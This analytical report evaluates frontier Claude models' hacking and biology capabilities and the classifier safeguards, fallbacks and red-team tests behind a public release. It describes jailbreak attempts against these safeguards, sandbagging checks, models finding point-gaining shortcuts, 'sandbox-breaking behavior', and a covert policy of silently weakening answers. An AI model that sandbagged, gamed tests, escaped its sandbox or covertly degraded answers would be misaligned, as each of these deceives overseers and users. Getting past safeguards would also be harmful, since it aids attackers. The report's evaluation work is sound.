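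| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 70.6 | 66.1 | 55.7 |
| FrontierBench (science and engineering tasks) | 43.3 | 33.8 | 21.1 |

Opus 5 was within a point of Fable 5 on four of these tests and ahead on the other two. Some of the tests are too small to establish a narrow margin on their own. DeepSWE, for example, has only 113 tasks, so the measured difference could be off by several points either way. But the results are consistent with each other, and Opus 5 was well ahead of its predecessor on all six.

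The FrontierBench result requires careful interpretation because Fable 5's safeguards sometimes redirect a request to the weaker Opus 4.8. When Anthropic ran the test itself, this happened in 26% of Fable 5's attempts and 4% of Opus 5's, so some of Opus 5's lead may come from its lighter safeguards. That is an advantage for a customer choosing between the two products, but comparing what the underlying models can do requires testing both with safeguards off.

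### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Anthropic did turn the safeguards off for its cyber tests, which compare Opus 5 with Mythos 5 and with the older Opus 4.8.

| Test and result | Size | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found at least a crash | About 830 targets | 79.4% | 80% | 38.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | About 830 targets | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| Firefox 147: at least partial success | 250 attempts | 87.2% | 90.0% | 68.8% |
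| Firefox 147: full exploits | 250 attempts | 131 (52.4%) | 221 (88.4%) | 22 (8.8%) |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 410 attempts | 99 | 132 | 2 |
| CyScenarioBench: success rate | 9 challenges | 33.7% | 47.0% | 24.4% |

In OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test, the model is given a way into an up-to-date piece of open-source software and has to find a flaw and exploit it. If all 830 targets were independent, the 90% interval for the difference between the two models' rates of finding flaws would run from about −3.8 to +2.6 points, which is within a 5-point margin. But the targets come from only 228 projects, and a model that finds a flaw in one part of a project may be more likely to find one in another. If the test were only as informative as 228 independent targets, the interval would be roughly −6.8 to +5.6, which extends beyond the margin. The two models can fairly be called similar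 at this task, but a claim that they are within 5 points of each other would need a calculation that accounts for targets from the same project.

Mythos 5 produced 13 full exploits on OSS-Fuzz, and the other model produced 4. These counts are so small that, if we treat the targets as independent, they are compatible with Mythos 5 being anything from barely better to about ten times better.

The Firefox test provides much stronger evidence of a gap. The model receives crashes from 50 categories and has five attempts per category to turn a crash into a working exploit. Mythos 5's success rate was 36 percentage points higher than Opus 5's. Even if the 250 attempts were only as informative as 50 independent ones, the 95% interval for the gap would be about 20 to 52 points.

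Anthropic also takes the Firefox result as evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. This seems wrong, because the test gives the models the crashes at the start. Partial success on the test means gaining some control over the processor's working memory, which is a step towards an exploit.

The gap is smaller on ExploitBench than on the Firefox test. Opus 5 gained full control in 24% of its attempts and Mythos 5 in 32%, so Opus 5 succeeded three-quarters as often. Anthropic's description of Opus 5's exploitation skill as "substantially behind" fits the Firefox result much better than this one.

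None of these results sets a reassuring upper limit on what Opus 5 can do. It wrote 131 working Firefox exploits, about six times as many as Opus 4.8, and 99 on ExploitBench, where Opus 4.8 wrote 2. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defenses, including the barrier that isolates a compromised page, but ExploitBench kept several of V8's main defenses on, and Opus 5 still succeeded. The tests show that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at exploitation but still very capable, so Anthropic was right to keep blocking exploit writing for ordinary users.

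### Longer time budgets

ExploitGym includes 869 known flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Anthropic ran it with time limits of two and six hours, and described Opus 5 as approaching Mythos 5 under the two-hour limit. thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 fell behind when both models had six hours. A developer that used only the two-hour limit could have concluded that the models were close to equal.

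Anthropic weakened the ExploitGym comparison by using each model to judge its own attempts. An attempt counts as a success only if the judge decides that the model exploited the intended flaw, so if one model was a more lenient judge, its score would be too high. Using the same judge for both models would solve this.

A biology test showed a similar pattern. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting and designing RNA sequences when both had two hours, but did slightly worse on most measures when they had 24 hours and could study earlier attempts. But more time doesn't always favor Mythos 5. In ProgramBench, where a model rebuilds a program over five long sessions, Opus 5 rose from 83% to 93% and Mythos 5 from 84% to 93%.

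Testers also have to decide whether to give the models equal time or equal money. Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, so an attacker with a fixed budget could run it about twice as often. Opus 5 succeeds on ExploitBench 24% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of two tries would succeed 42% of the time, compared with 32% for one try by Mythos 5. The real benefit would be smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard flaws. Still, a gap measured at equal time could shrink or disappear at equal cost. thezvi raises this issue about Anthropic's risk thresholds, and accepts that Opus 5 should pass wherever Mythos 5 did if its lower price and higher speed don't change the result.

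### The UK institute's practice networks

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The model starts with a way in and has to reach a final goal, such as stealing data, by linking several attacks. It can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic reproduces the institute's findings in the system card:

- On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, Opus 5 finished 8 of 10 attempts. The institute called this comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.
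- Doing Life is a similar network with basic defenses such as antivirus software. No model has completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models.
- On Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but did not finish. Only Mythos Preview has, in 3 of 10 attempts.

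These results do not fit a simple ranking with Mythos 5 on top. They are also too few to show that the two models are equally capable, since 8 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. The institute expected models to do better with more tokens, so the results are not an upper limit on what Opus 5 could do on these networks. Real companies may be harder targets, because nobody was actively defending the simulated networks.

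The institute concluded that Opus 5 is about as capable as the Mythos models of attacking small, weakly defended networks. That finding still matters for release, because attackers can do a lot of damage to such networks without new exploits. thezvi doubts that Opus 5 belongs in the same category as the Mythos models, though he sees how the institute reached that view from its tests.

### AI research

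Anthropic describes Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research. Opus 5 did better on three of six automated research tasks and worse on the others. When asked to speed up the training of a language model that humans had already optimized, Opus 5 made training 14.19 times faster and Mythos 5 made it 8.36 times faster. When asked to build a compiler, Mythos 5 passed 85.3% of the complex tests and Opus 5 passed 80.9%.

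The September system card for Mythos 5.1 describes another test, CoBench, in which models diagnose problems that Anthropic's engineers have already solved in their work. Opus 5 scored highest, slightly ahead of Mythos 5.1 and further ahead of Mythos 5. Yet when Anthropic used the models, Mythos 5.1 seemed somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations, which would be a difference in elicitation.

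Comparable results here could support a release only if Mythos 5 was safely below Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic can no longer use its automated tasks to show that, because recent models beat the highest human thresholds on almost all of them, so it relies mainly on its staff's judgment. CoBench may come to provide a better upper limit on a model's ability, because Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%.

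### Why Anthropic ranked Opus 5 lower in biology

The lighter biology safeguards on Opus 5 depend on Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5 is stronger in biology, but the automated results mostly favor Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a virology exam, against 0.56 for Mythos 5 and an average of 0.221 for human experts. In another test, the models predicted which altered virus shells would assemble correctly, and Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 under all five sets of conditions. Opus 5 also led on eight of Anthropic's nine reported results for general life sciences, which range from analyzing genetic data to designing proteins. The exception was finding and fixing errors in laboratory procedures, where Mythos 5 led.

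Some of these leads are too small to mean much. When Anthropic ran an updated version of the virology exam in September, the order reversed, and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 to Opus 5's 0.55. Anthropic said it did not consider the changes meaningful. That is reasonable, but it means the exam cannot show that either model is stronger.

Anthropic's main evidence for ranking Opus 5 below Mythos 5 is the 24-hour protein-design experiment, in which Mythos 5 completed its only run and Opus 5 failed both of its runs. If the models were equally likely to succeed and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, the successful run would be Mythos 5's a third of the time. The way Opus 5 failed adds some information, because it got stuck checking its work and in one run produced nothing for the last eight hours.

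thezvi rejects Anthropic's reasoning. He argues that better instructions could make up for these weaknesses, and that no sensible user would let a model waste eight hours of an expensive experiment without stepping in. He also suspects that Anthropic set the model's effort level too high.

Anthropic's coding results support him. On FrontierCode, Opus 5 did worse at the highest effort settings because it made more changes than the task required. A brief instruction to stay within the task fixed most of this, and Anthropic concluded that the problem was not mainly a limitation of the model. Yet it had described a similar tendency to do unnecessary work in biology as a limitation. This tendency may be harder to correct in a day-long research project than in a coding task, but Anthropic doesn't report trying to correct it in biology.

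Anthropic has good reason to care about long projects, because it thinks the greatest biological risk comes from models that can carry out long, open-ended research, and short tests don't measure that ability well. Opus 5's weaker results when given 24 hours in the RNA test are consistent with a real disadvantage at such work. But three runs and one modest difference are weak support for lighter safeguards when most of the other results suggest otherwise.

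A better test would repeat the protein experiment many times with the final version of Opus 5. Skilled users would write the instructions and step in when either model got stuck. Anthropic could also ask the same experts to rate both models, which would be more informative than another automated exam. It did this for Mythos 5.1, and the biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the newer model as equally or less helpful.

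### Saturated tests and capability indexes

A test is called saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models. This can happen at scores well below 100% if some tasks are impossible. Epoch AI treats 65% as the highest possible score on ExploitGym, because the test's creators estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws allow a full exploit. Saturation also contributed to the dispute about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Many of the tests people first used to compare them were nearly saturated, and newer, harder ones revealed a large gap in exploit writing.

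OSS-Fuzz might have the same problem. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 each found at least a crash on about 80% of the targets, and some of the remaining targets may have no flaw that any model could find. If so, the similar scores would mean only that both models had reached the limit of the test. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public test of finding flaws in source code, so this part of the comparison is hard to check with another public test.

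A capability index combines many tests into one number. Epoch AI's method uses all the scores together to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's capability, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's cyber index put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 scored within a point of each other in July on Anthropic's general index, which uses the same method. Anthropic recalculated the index in September with more tests and got 160.7 for Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is much better at exploiting Firefox despite the similar scores, so a general index can support a claim about overall capability but can't set an upper limit on one dangerous skill.

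The uncertainty in Anthropic's index may also be larger than its reported intervals. The company recalculates the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the tests, and reports the range that covers 95% of the results. These selections overlap heavily, so the results are similar. Unless the company corrected for this, the method would produce an interval about half as wide as a standard one for a simple average.

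### Contamination and deliberate underperformance

A model may do well on a test because its training data contained the answers, which is called contamination. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, and Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, so it could include information about some of them. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, which is a fairly safe error when estimating an upper limit on its capability. In a comparison, though, it can make a weaker model look equal to a stronger one if only the weaker one was trained on the answers.

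Testers can reduce contamination by keeping tasks private, as Irregular does with CyScenarioBench, or by using events that happened after the models' training data ends. Cheng and colleagues used the second method when they tested models on 12 thefts from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. All 12 thefts became known after every tested model's training cutoff.

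A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When a test is meant to set an upper limit on a model's abilities, this is the more dangerous error, because the model would look safer than it is. Anthropic checked for sandbagging by reviewing 850 records of Opus 5 working on tests of dangerous abilities: 500 in biology, 200 in cybersecurity and 150 in AI research. An automated grader flagged 18 as possibly concerning or strange. In 16 of those, the model had found a way to gain points but treated it as cheating. The other two involved odd behavior in a test about avoiding DNA screening.

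Anthropic saw no sign of sandbagging that would have affected its results, but the review would be less likely to catch a model that held back without writing about it. A model can also underperform openly. In September, Anthropic reported that even a version of Mythos 5.1 without its harmlessness safeguards sometimes refused biology tasks or did them poorly. Testers who count refusals as failures will underestimate what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

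### Whether leaving out cyber training limits cyber skill

Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that the company presents the gap in exploitation skill between the two models as deliberate. Leaving out this training may have widened the gap, but Opus 5 still became much better at hacking than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had also avoided training on cyber tasks. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved because it became more capable in general. Writing exploits relies on programming, reasoning and persistence, which developers want to improve for ordinary customers.

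The comparison with Mythos 5 cannot show how much the missing training mattered, because the models differ in other ways. thezvi suspects size also matters, and that larger models have a particular advantage on the most complex and dangerous tasks. He expects keeping the model smaller and avoiding cyber training "won't work for long".

To measure how leaving out cyber training affects hacking skill, a developer could train a pair of models at each of several sizes, identical except that only one is trained on cyber tasks, and test them all. Without this experiment, leaving out cyber training is a reasonable precaution but a poor basis for setting an upper limit on a model's hacking skill. The developer still has to test that skill directly in each new model.

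## Releasing the same model behind safeguards

Claude Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts, so Anthropic's case for selling Fable 5 to the public depends on its safeguards. They have to stop skilled attackers without blocking so much ordinary work that customers no longer get the model they are paying for.

### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic can switch off the safeguards for one field at a time for particular users. At launch, it gave its Project Glasswing partners the model without the cyber safeguards. It planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still on.

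This arrangement saves Anthropic from training a second model, and it can tighten or loosen the public rules without retraining anything but the classifiers. The drawback is that anyone who gets past Fable 5's safeguards reaches the abilities of Mythos 5, whereas getting past Opus 5's safeguards only gives access to a model that is weaker than Mythos 5 at writing exploits.

### What happens to a request

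For cybersecurity, Anthropic checks each exchange in stages:

1. A probe screens all traffic. It is a detector that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.
2. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the system sends it to a language-model classifier trained to recognize harmful cyber requests.
3. The system combines the two verdicts and decides whether to block the exchange.
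4. If it does, Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that its automated red-teamers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works on its own, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

What the user sees depends on the product. According to Anthropic (2026), the web, desktop and mobile apps switch to Opus 4.8 automatically and tell the user which model answered. The programming interface blocks the request by default and returns a reason, though developers can have another model answer. A company that builds a product on Fable 5 therefore has to decide what its customers will see.

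Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently in its cyber tests and Fable 5 then performed almost exactly like the older model. This is a good argument as long as the classifiers fire. But blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, which can still help the user and has lighter safeguards. Anthropic's automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of a set of short hacking tasks. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, the September upgrade, ran on the fallback model. A developer that uses fallback should therefore test both models as one product.

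### Four categories of cyber use

When Fable 5 returned to the market after its suspension, Anthropic published the rules that its cyber classifiers are meant to follow:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in), writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
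| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, responding to incidents | Allow, apart from accidental blocks |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders. The high-risk category is harder to handle because it includes the daily work of many security professionals. A penetration tester and a criminal can send the same request, but the tester has the system owner's permission. A classifier cannot verify permission from the text, so Fable 5 blocks both.

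The rule about finding flaws is also difficult to apply. The classifier would have to predict how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it, and the right answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

### The trade between missed harm and blocked work

A classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one. Anthropic manages this trade-off with what it calls a safety margin, a band of harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks on purpose. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

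As an illustration, suppose that 100 out of every million requests are harmful:

| Safety margin | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Wide | 99 | 1 | 50,000 |

The wide margin stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 45,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the nine requests could do. Even with the narrow margin, 98% of the blocked requests are harmless, because harmful requests are rare. Users will therefore see many mistaken blocks even if the classifier is quite accurate.

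A developer can also reduce mistaken blocks by building a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. When a developer announces that it blocks fewer requests, readers can't tell whether the classifier improved or the developer chose to let more harmful requests through, unless the developer also reports how many harmful requests the new version catches.

Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not supposed to block that kind of request. Blocks that stop an authorized penetration tester from using Fable 5 for work don't count, so the false positive rate understates how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users.

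### How testers attacked the safeguards before launch

Anthropic first tested whether the classifiers recognized undisguised hacking. It set Fable 5 to block flagged requests instead of falling back, and the model made no progress on the cyber tests. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this test involved no attempt to evade the safeguards. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

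To test how well the safeguards resisted attempts to bypass them, Anthropic wrote a set of realistic hacking tasks. It chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that any failure by the new model would be due to the safeguards and not to a lack of skill. Testers looked for both single-task and universal jailbreaks.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
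| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one method, about five on another | One working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
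| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Failed to create ransomware |

The automated attacker gives the clearest evidence of improvement because Anthropic ran it on several models. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. But most of these tasks were simple, and some were as basic as encrypting files on another computer.

Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. But the UK institute got answers to single harmful questions within a few hours using a jailbreak it developed itself. Resistance to known jailbreaks is therefore a minimum requirement, and only weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

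The institute did not reliably get the model to complete long attacks from start to finish. It called its results interim and was still modifying its method when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic said in its launch post that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on complex, realistic tasks. Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit showed that a skilled team could get a serious piece of hacking past nearly the same defenses in about a week. This does not strictly contradict Anthropic's statement, because Trajectory Labs used Opus 4.8 behind Fable-like safeguards.

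### What 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak shows

The bug bounty's 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak put an upper limit on how often such testers find one, much as *n* failed attempts put a limit of about 3/*n* on a model's success rate. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then:

*P*(none) = *e*^(−*rT*)

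The 95% upper bound is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of finding no universal jailbreaks. Setting *e*^(−*rT*) to 0.05 gives *rT* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*T*. For 1,000 hours, that is about one universal jailbreak every 333 hours. Ten people working eight hours a day would put in 333 hours in just over four days. So the result is compatible with a small team finding a universal jailbreak within a week, if the team is as skilled as the bounty's participants.

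Anthropic inferred the figure of "on the order of 1,000 hours" from about 100,000 attempts, which implies an average of 36 seconds per attempt. If the average was half that, testers spent 500 hours and the bound doubles to 6 per 1,000 hours. In addition, the testers attacked Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe.

The private competition did use Fable 5, but it was much smaller. If its 2,000 submissions also took 36 seconds each, they total only 20 hours, which gives an upper bound of 150 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. Anthropic lists the competition's short duration and small volume among the reasons for limited confidence.

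Attackers' skill matters even more than the hours they spend, so a bound from one group does not carry over to a more skilled one. The UK institute's experts made more progress in about two days than the bounty's participants seem to have made in 1,000 hours, although the two groups worked under different conditions. The bounty's participants also could not connect their own software to the model, so they could not automate their attacks on a large scale, and they could not go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Real attackers may be able to do both.

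Assuming a constant rate is also optimistic, because attackers learn from each other and a method that almost works can make the next one easier to find. The public bounty's two single-task jailbreaks could have been methods of this kind, although Anthropic says both involved simpler tasks and needed changes for each question.

Anthropic kept its claims within what this evidence supports. It expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Several days is short for a product that stays on sale for months, so monitoring is essential.

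### Whether Fable performs like Mythos

Anthropic said in its launch post that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5. The second claim is almost true by definition, since the same model answers in both cases. Customers want to know how often fallback affects their own work, and an average over all sessions can mislead them about that.

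Suppose 2% of sessions belong to biologists and 90% of those sessions trigger a fallback. If 3.3% of other sessions also do, the overall rate is only 5%. Anthropic could truthfully report that 95% of sessions were unaffected, even though biologists could hardly use the model for their work.

Security professionals had a similar problem. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that Fable 5 automatically rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics, though Anthropic's own rules list incident response as benign. The Hacker News adds that the figure of under 5% covers every fallback, including justified ones, so it is not a false positive rate. It gives an upper bound on the disruption in an average session.

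Counting sessions also hides the effect of session length. If each request has a 0.25% chance of triggering a fallback, about 5% of sessions with 20 requests will have at least one, compared with 63% of sessions with 400 requests. Anthropic advertises Fable 5 for long, complex tasks, where its lead over other models is greatest, and those tasks give the classifiers the most chances to trigger a fallback.

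Fallbacks also affect ordinary technical work, and they occurred in about a quarter of Fable 5's attempts at FrontierBench. In September, Anthropic published scores for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, and paddo noted that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. He attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. He also describes users' complaints in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent after its return. An outside benchmarking company found that the weights had not changed, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had added a new classifier before the return, which blocked a reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases.

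Fable 5 was still the better product on average. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 four points above Opus 4.8 on its general index, with fallback switched on. This score is a fairer measure for customers than one without safeguards because it reflects the product they can buy.

Refusal rates are a poor substitute for fallback rates because an answer from Opus 4.8 does not count as a refusal. In Anthropic's tests of sensitive but harmless questions, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% on the programming interface, but those questions covered general policy areas such as violence and child safety. To show what users lose because of the safeguards, Anthropic would need to publish fallback rates by profession and type of task, along with the share of fallbacks that were mistakes.

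### The hidden limits on AI research

The launch version of Fable 5 also had a safeguard against work on developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them. When it detected such work, it made the model's answers worse without telling the user. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in a paragraph of its 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

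Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would help other companies build equally dangerous models faster, without equally good safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it said a technical restriction would also work on the companies most willing to break those terms. Keeping the restriction secret has a practical advantage, because evaders who notice a block know to try something else.

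Researchers objected. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy anti-science. The policy analyst Dean Ball said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research, which would increase its lead. The blogger thezvi thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help competitors but that hiding the limits was a serious mistake.

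Anthropic apologized within about a day and agreed to make the safeguard visible. By June 11, it had revised the system card to say that these requests also fall back to an Opus model. An Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the new version.

The hidden limits affected few requests, but they made other evidence less trustworthy. An outside tester who got a poor answer about AI development could not tell whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had weakened the answer. The limits also contradicted the claim that Fable 5 performed like Mythos 5 whenever there was no fallback, since Fable 5 itself gave these deliberately worse answers. Visible fallback lets customers and testers see which answers a safeguard has affected.

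### The broad block on biology

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, including many that were clearly harmless. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on August 7, 2026, explains that the company could either release the model with a crude classifier or delay it by weeks or months to build a precise one. Anthropic chose the earlier release, which benefited customers in other fields but disadvantaged people who wanted help with biology.

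Dual use makes it difficult for safeguards to block only harmful requests in biology too. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from parts of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. A request to study such a toxin could come from a drug company or from someone planning to poison people.

Over the summer, Anthropic rewrote its rules for which biology content the classifier should block, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. The new version reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Users could now ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Fable 5 still redirected virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional researchers and drug developers therefore could not yet use it for their work. If most of the earlier fallbacks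 came from everyday health questions, virologists might have noticed no improvement.

Anthropic said the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 85% reduction came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

By August, blocked biology questions also went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic justified this by ranking Opus 5 below Fable 5 in biology, but its evidence for that ranking is weak. If the two models are about equally capable, redirecting a dangerous question from Fable 5 to Opus 5 offers little protection, and safety depends on Opus 5's own biology safeguards.

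Classifiers also don't prevent theft. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biology abilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights, but did not think such states were prioritizing this. Anthropic would face this risk even if it had limited the model to vetted users, so the risk is more a reason to improve security than an argument against the public release.

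### How Anthropic loosened the rules

Anthropic relaxed its safeguards several times in five months:

| Date (2026) | Model | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 24 | Opus 5 | Users may search source code for flaws | Fewer mistaken blocks than on Fable 5 |
| August 7 | Fable 5 | Users may ask everyday health and educational questions | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Users may search source code for flaws | Roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users |
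| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | Classifiers block less often | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

If these figures are comparable, Fable 5.2 blocks about 16% as many cyber requests and 9% as many biology requests as Fable 5 did at launch. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products and groups of users. Axios also reports an 85% reduction in biology interventions for Fable 5.1, but this is probably the same August improvement, since Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

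There was commercial pressure to make these changes. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

Anthropic published evidence on how often Fable 5.1's classifiers missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones. The classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful cyber requests in Anthropic's test, and they blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5's had. They still blocked more of it than Opus 5's did, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model. The automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. This is the right kind of evidence for loosening a safeguard because it suggests the classifiers had become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

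Outside testing of Fable 5.1 was less extensive than it looks from the number of prompts. Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. By the same calculation as before, the upper bound for testers of that skill is about 40 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could use as a weapon. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful answers to only two, both dual-use.

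Trajectory Labs produced working exploits in four sessions, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable 5.1's help. It could check this by giving the weaker model the same tasks, testers and amount of time, with and without access to Fable 5.1. The difference in results would show how much Fable 5.1 contributed.

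Letting everyone search source code also seems to conflict with the rules Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, which said that Fable should not find flaws that other widely available models would miss. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. A security firm also told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. If Fable 5.2 still lets anyone search source code, the public can now look for the kind of flaws that the earlier rules were meant to keep out of reach. Anthropic can argue that defenders gain more than attackers, but that is different from arguing that the safeguards block the dangerous use.

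According to Pogorelec, Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. Blocked cybersecurity requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, while blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. Keeping the older model for cybersecurity is sensible because Opus 5 is much better at writing exploits.

In biology, Anthropic loosened the safeguards while the model behind them became more helpful to experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise that gave teams of specialists 16 hours to complete a research task with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model is still far from replacing good scientific judgment. But each harmful request that the classifier misses could now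 do more damage, so Anthropic needs a lower miss rate just to keep the risk the same.

### How OpenAI's approach compares

Like Anthropic, OpenAI sells the public models with more hacking ability than customers are supposed to use. In June, a failure of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 would have given attackers more hacking ability than a failure of those on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 points out of 16, GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44, and Opus 4.8, the model that answered Fable 5's blocked requests, averaged 5.56. The UK institute also found Mythos 5 ahead of GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model it had tested on its expert tasks.

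This changed in September with GPT-6 Astra. The model is above OpenAI's own "critical" cyber threshold, so OpenAI can hardly argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. The company's case for wider access therefore also has to depend heavily on safeguards.

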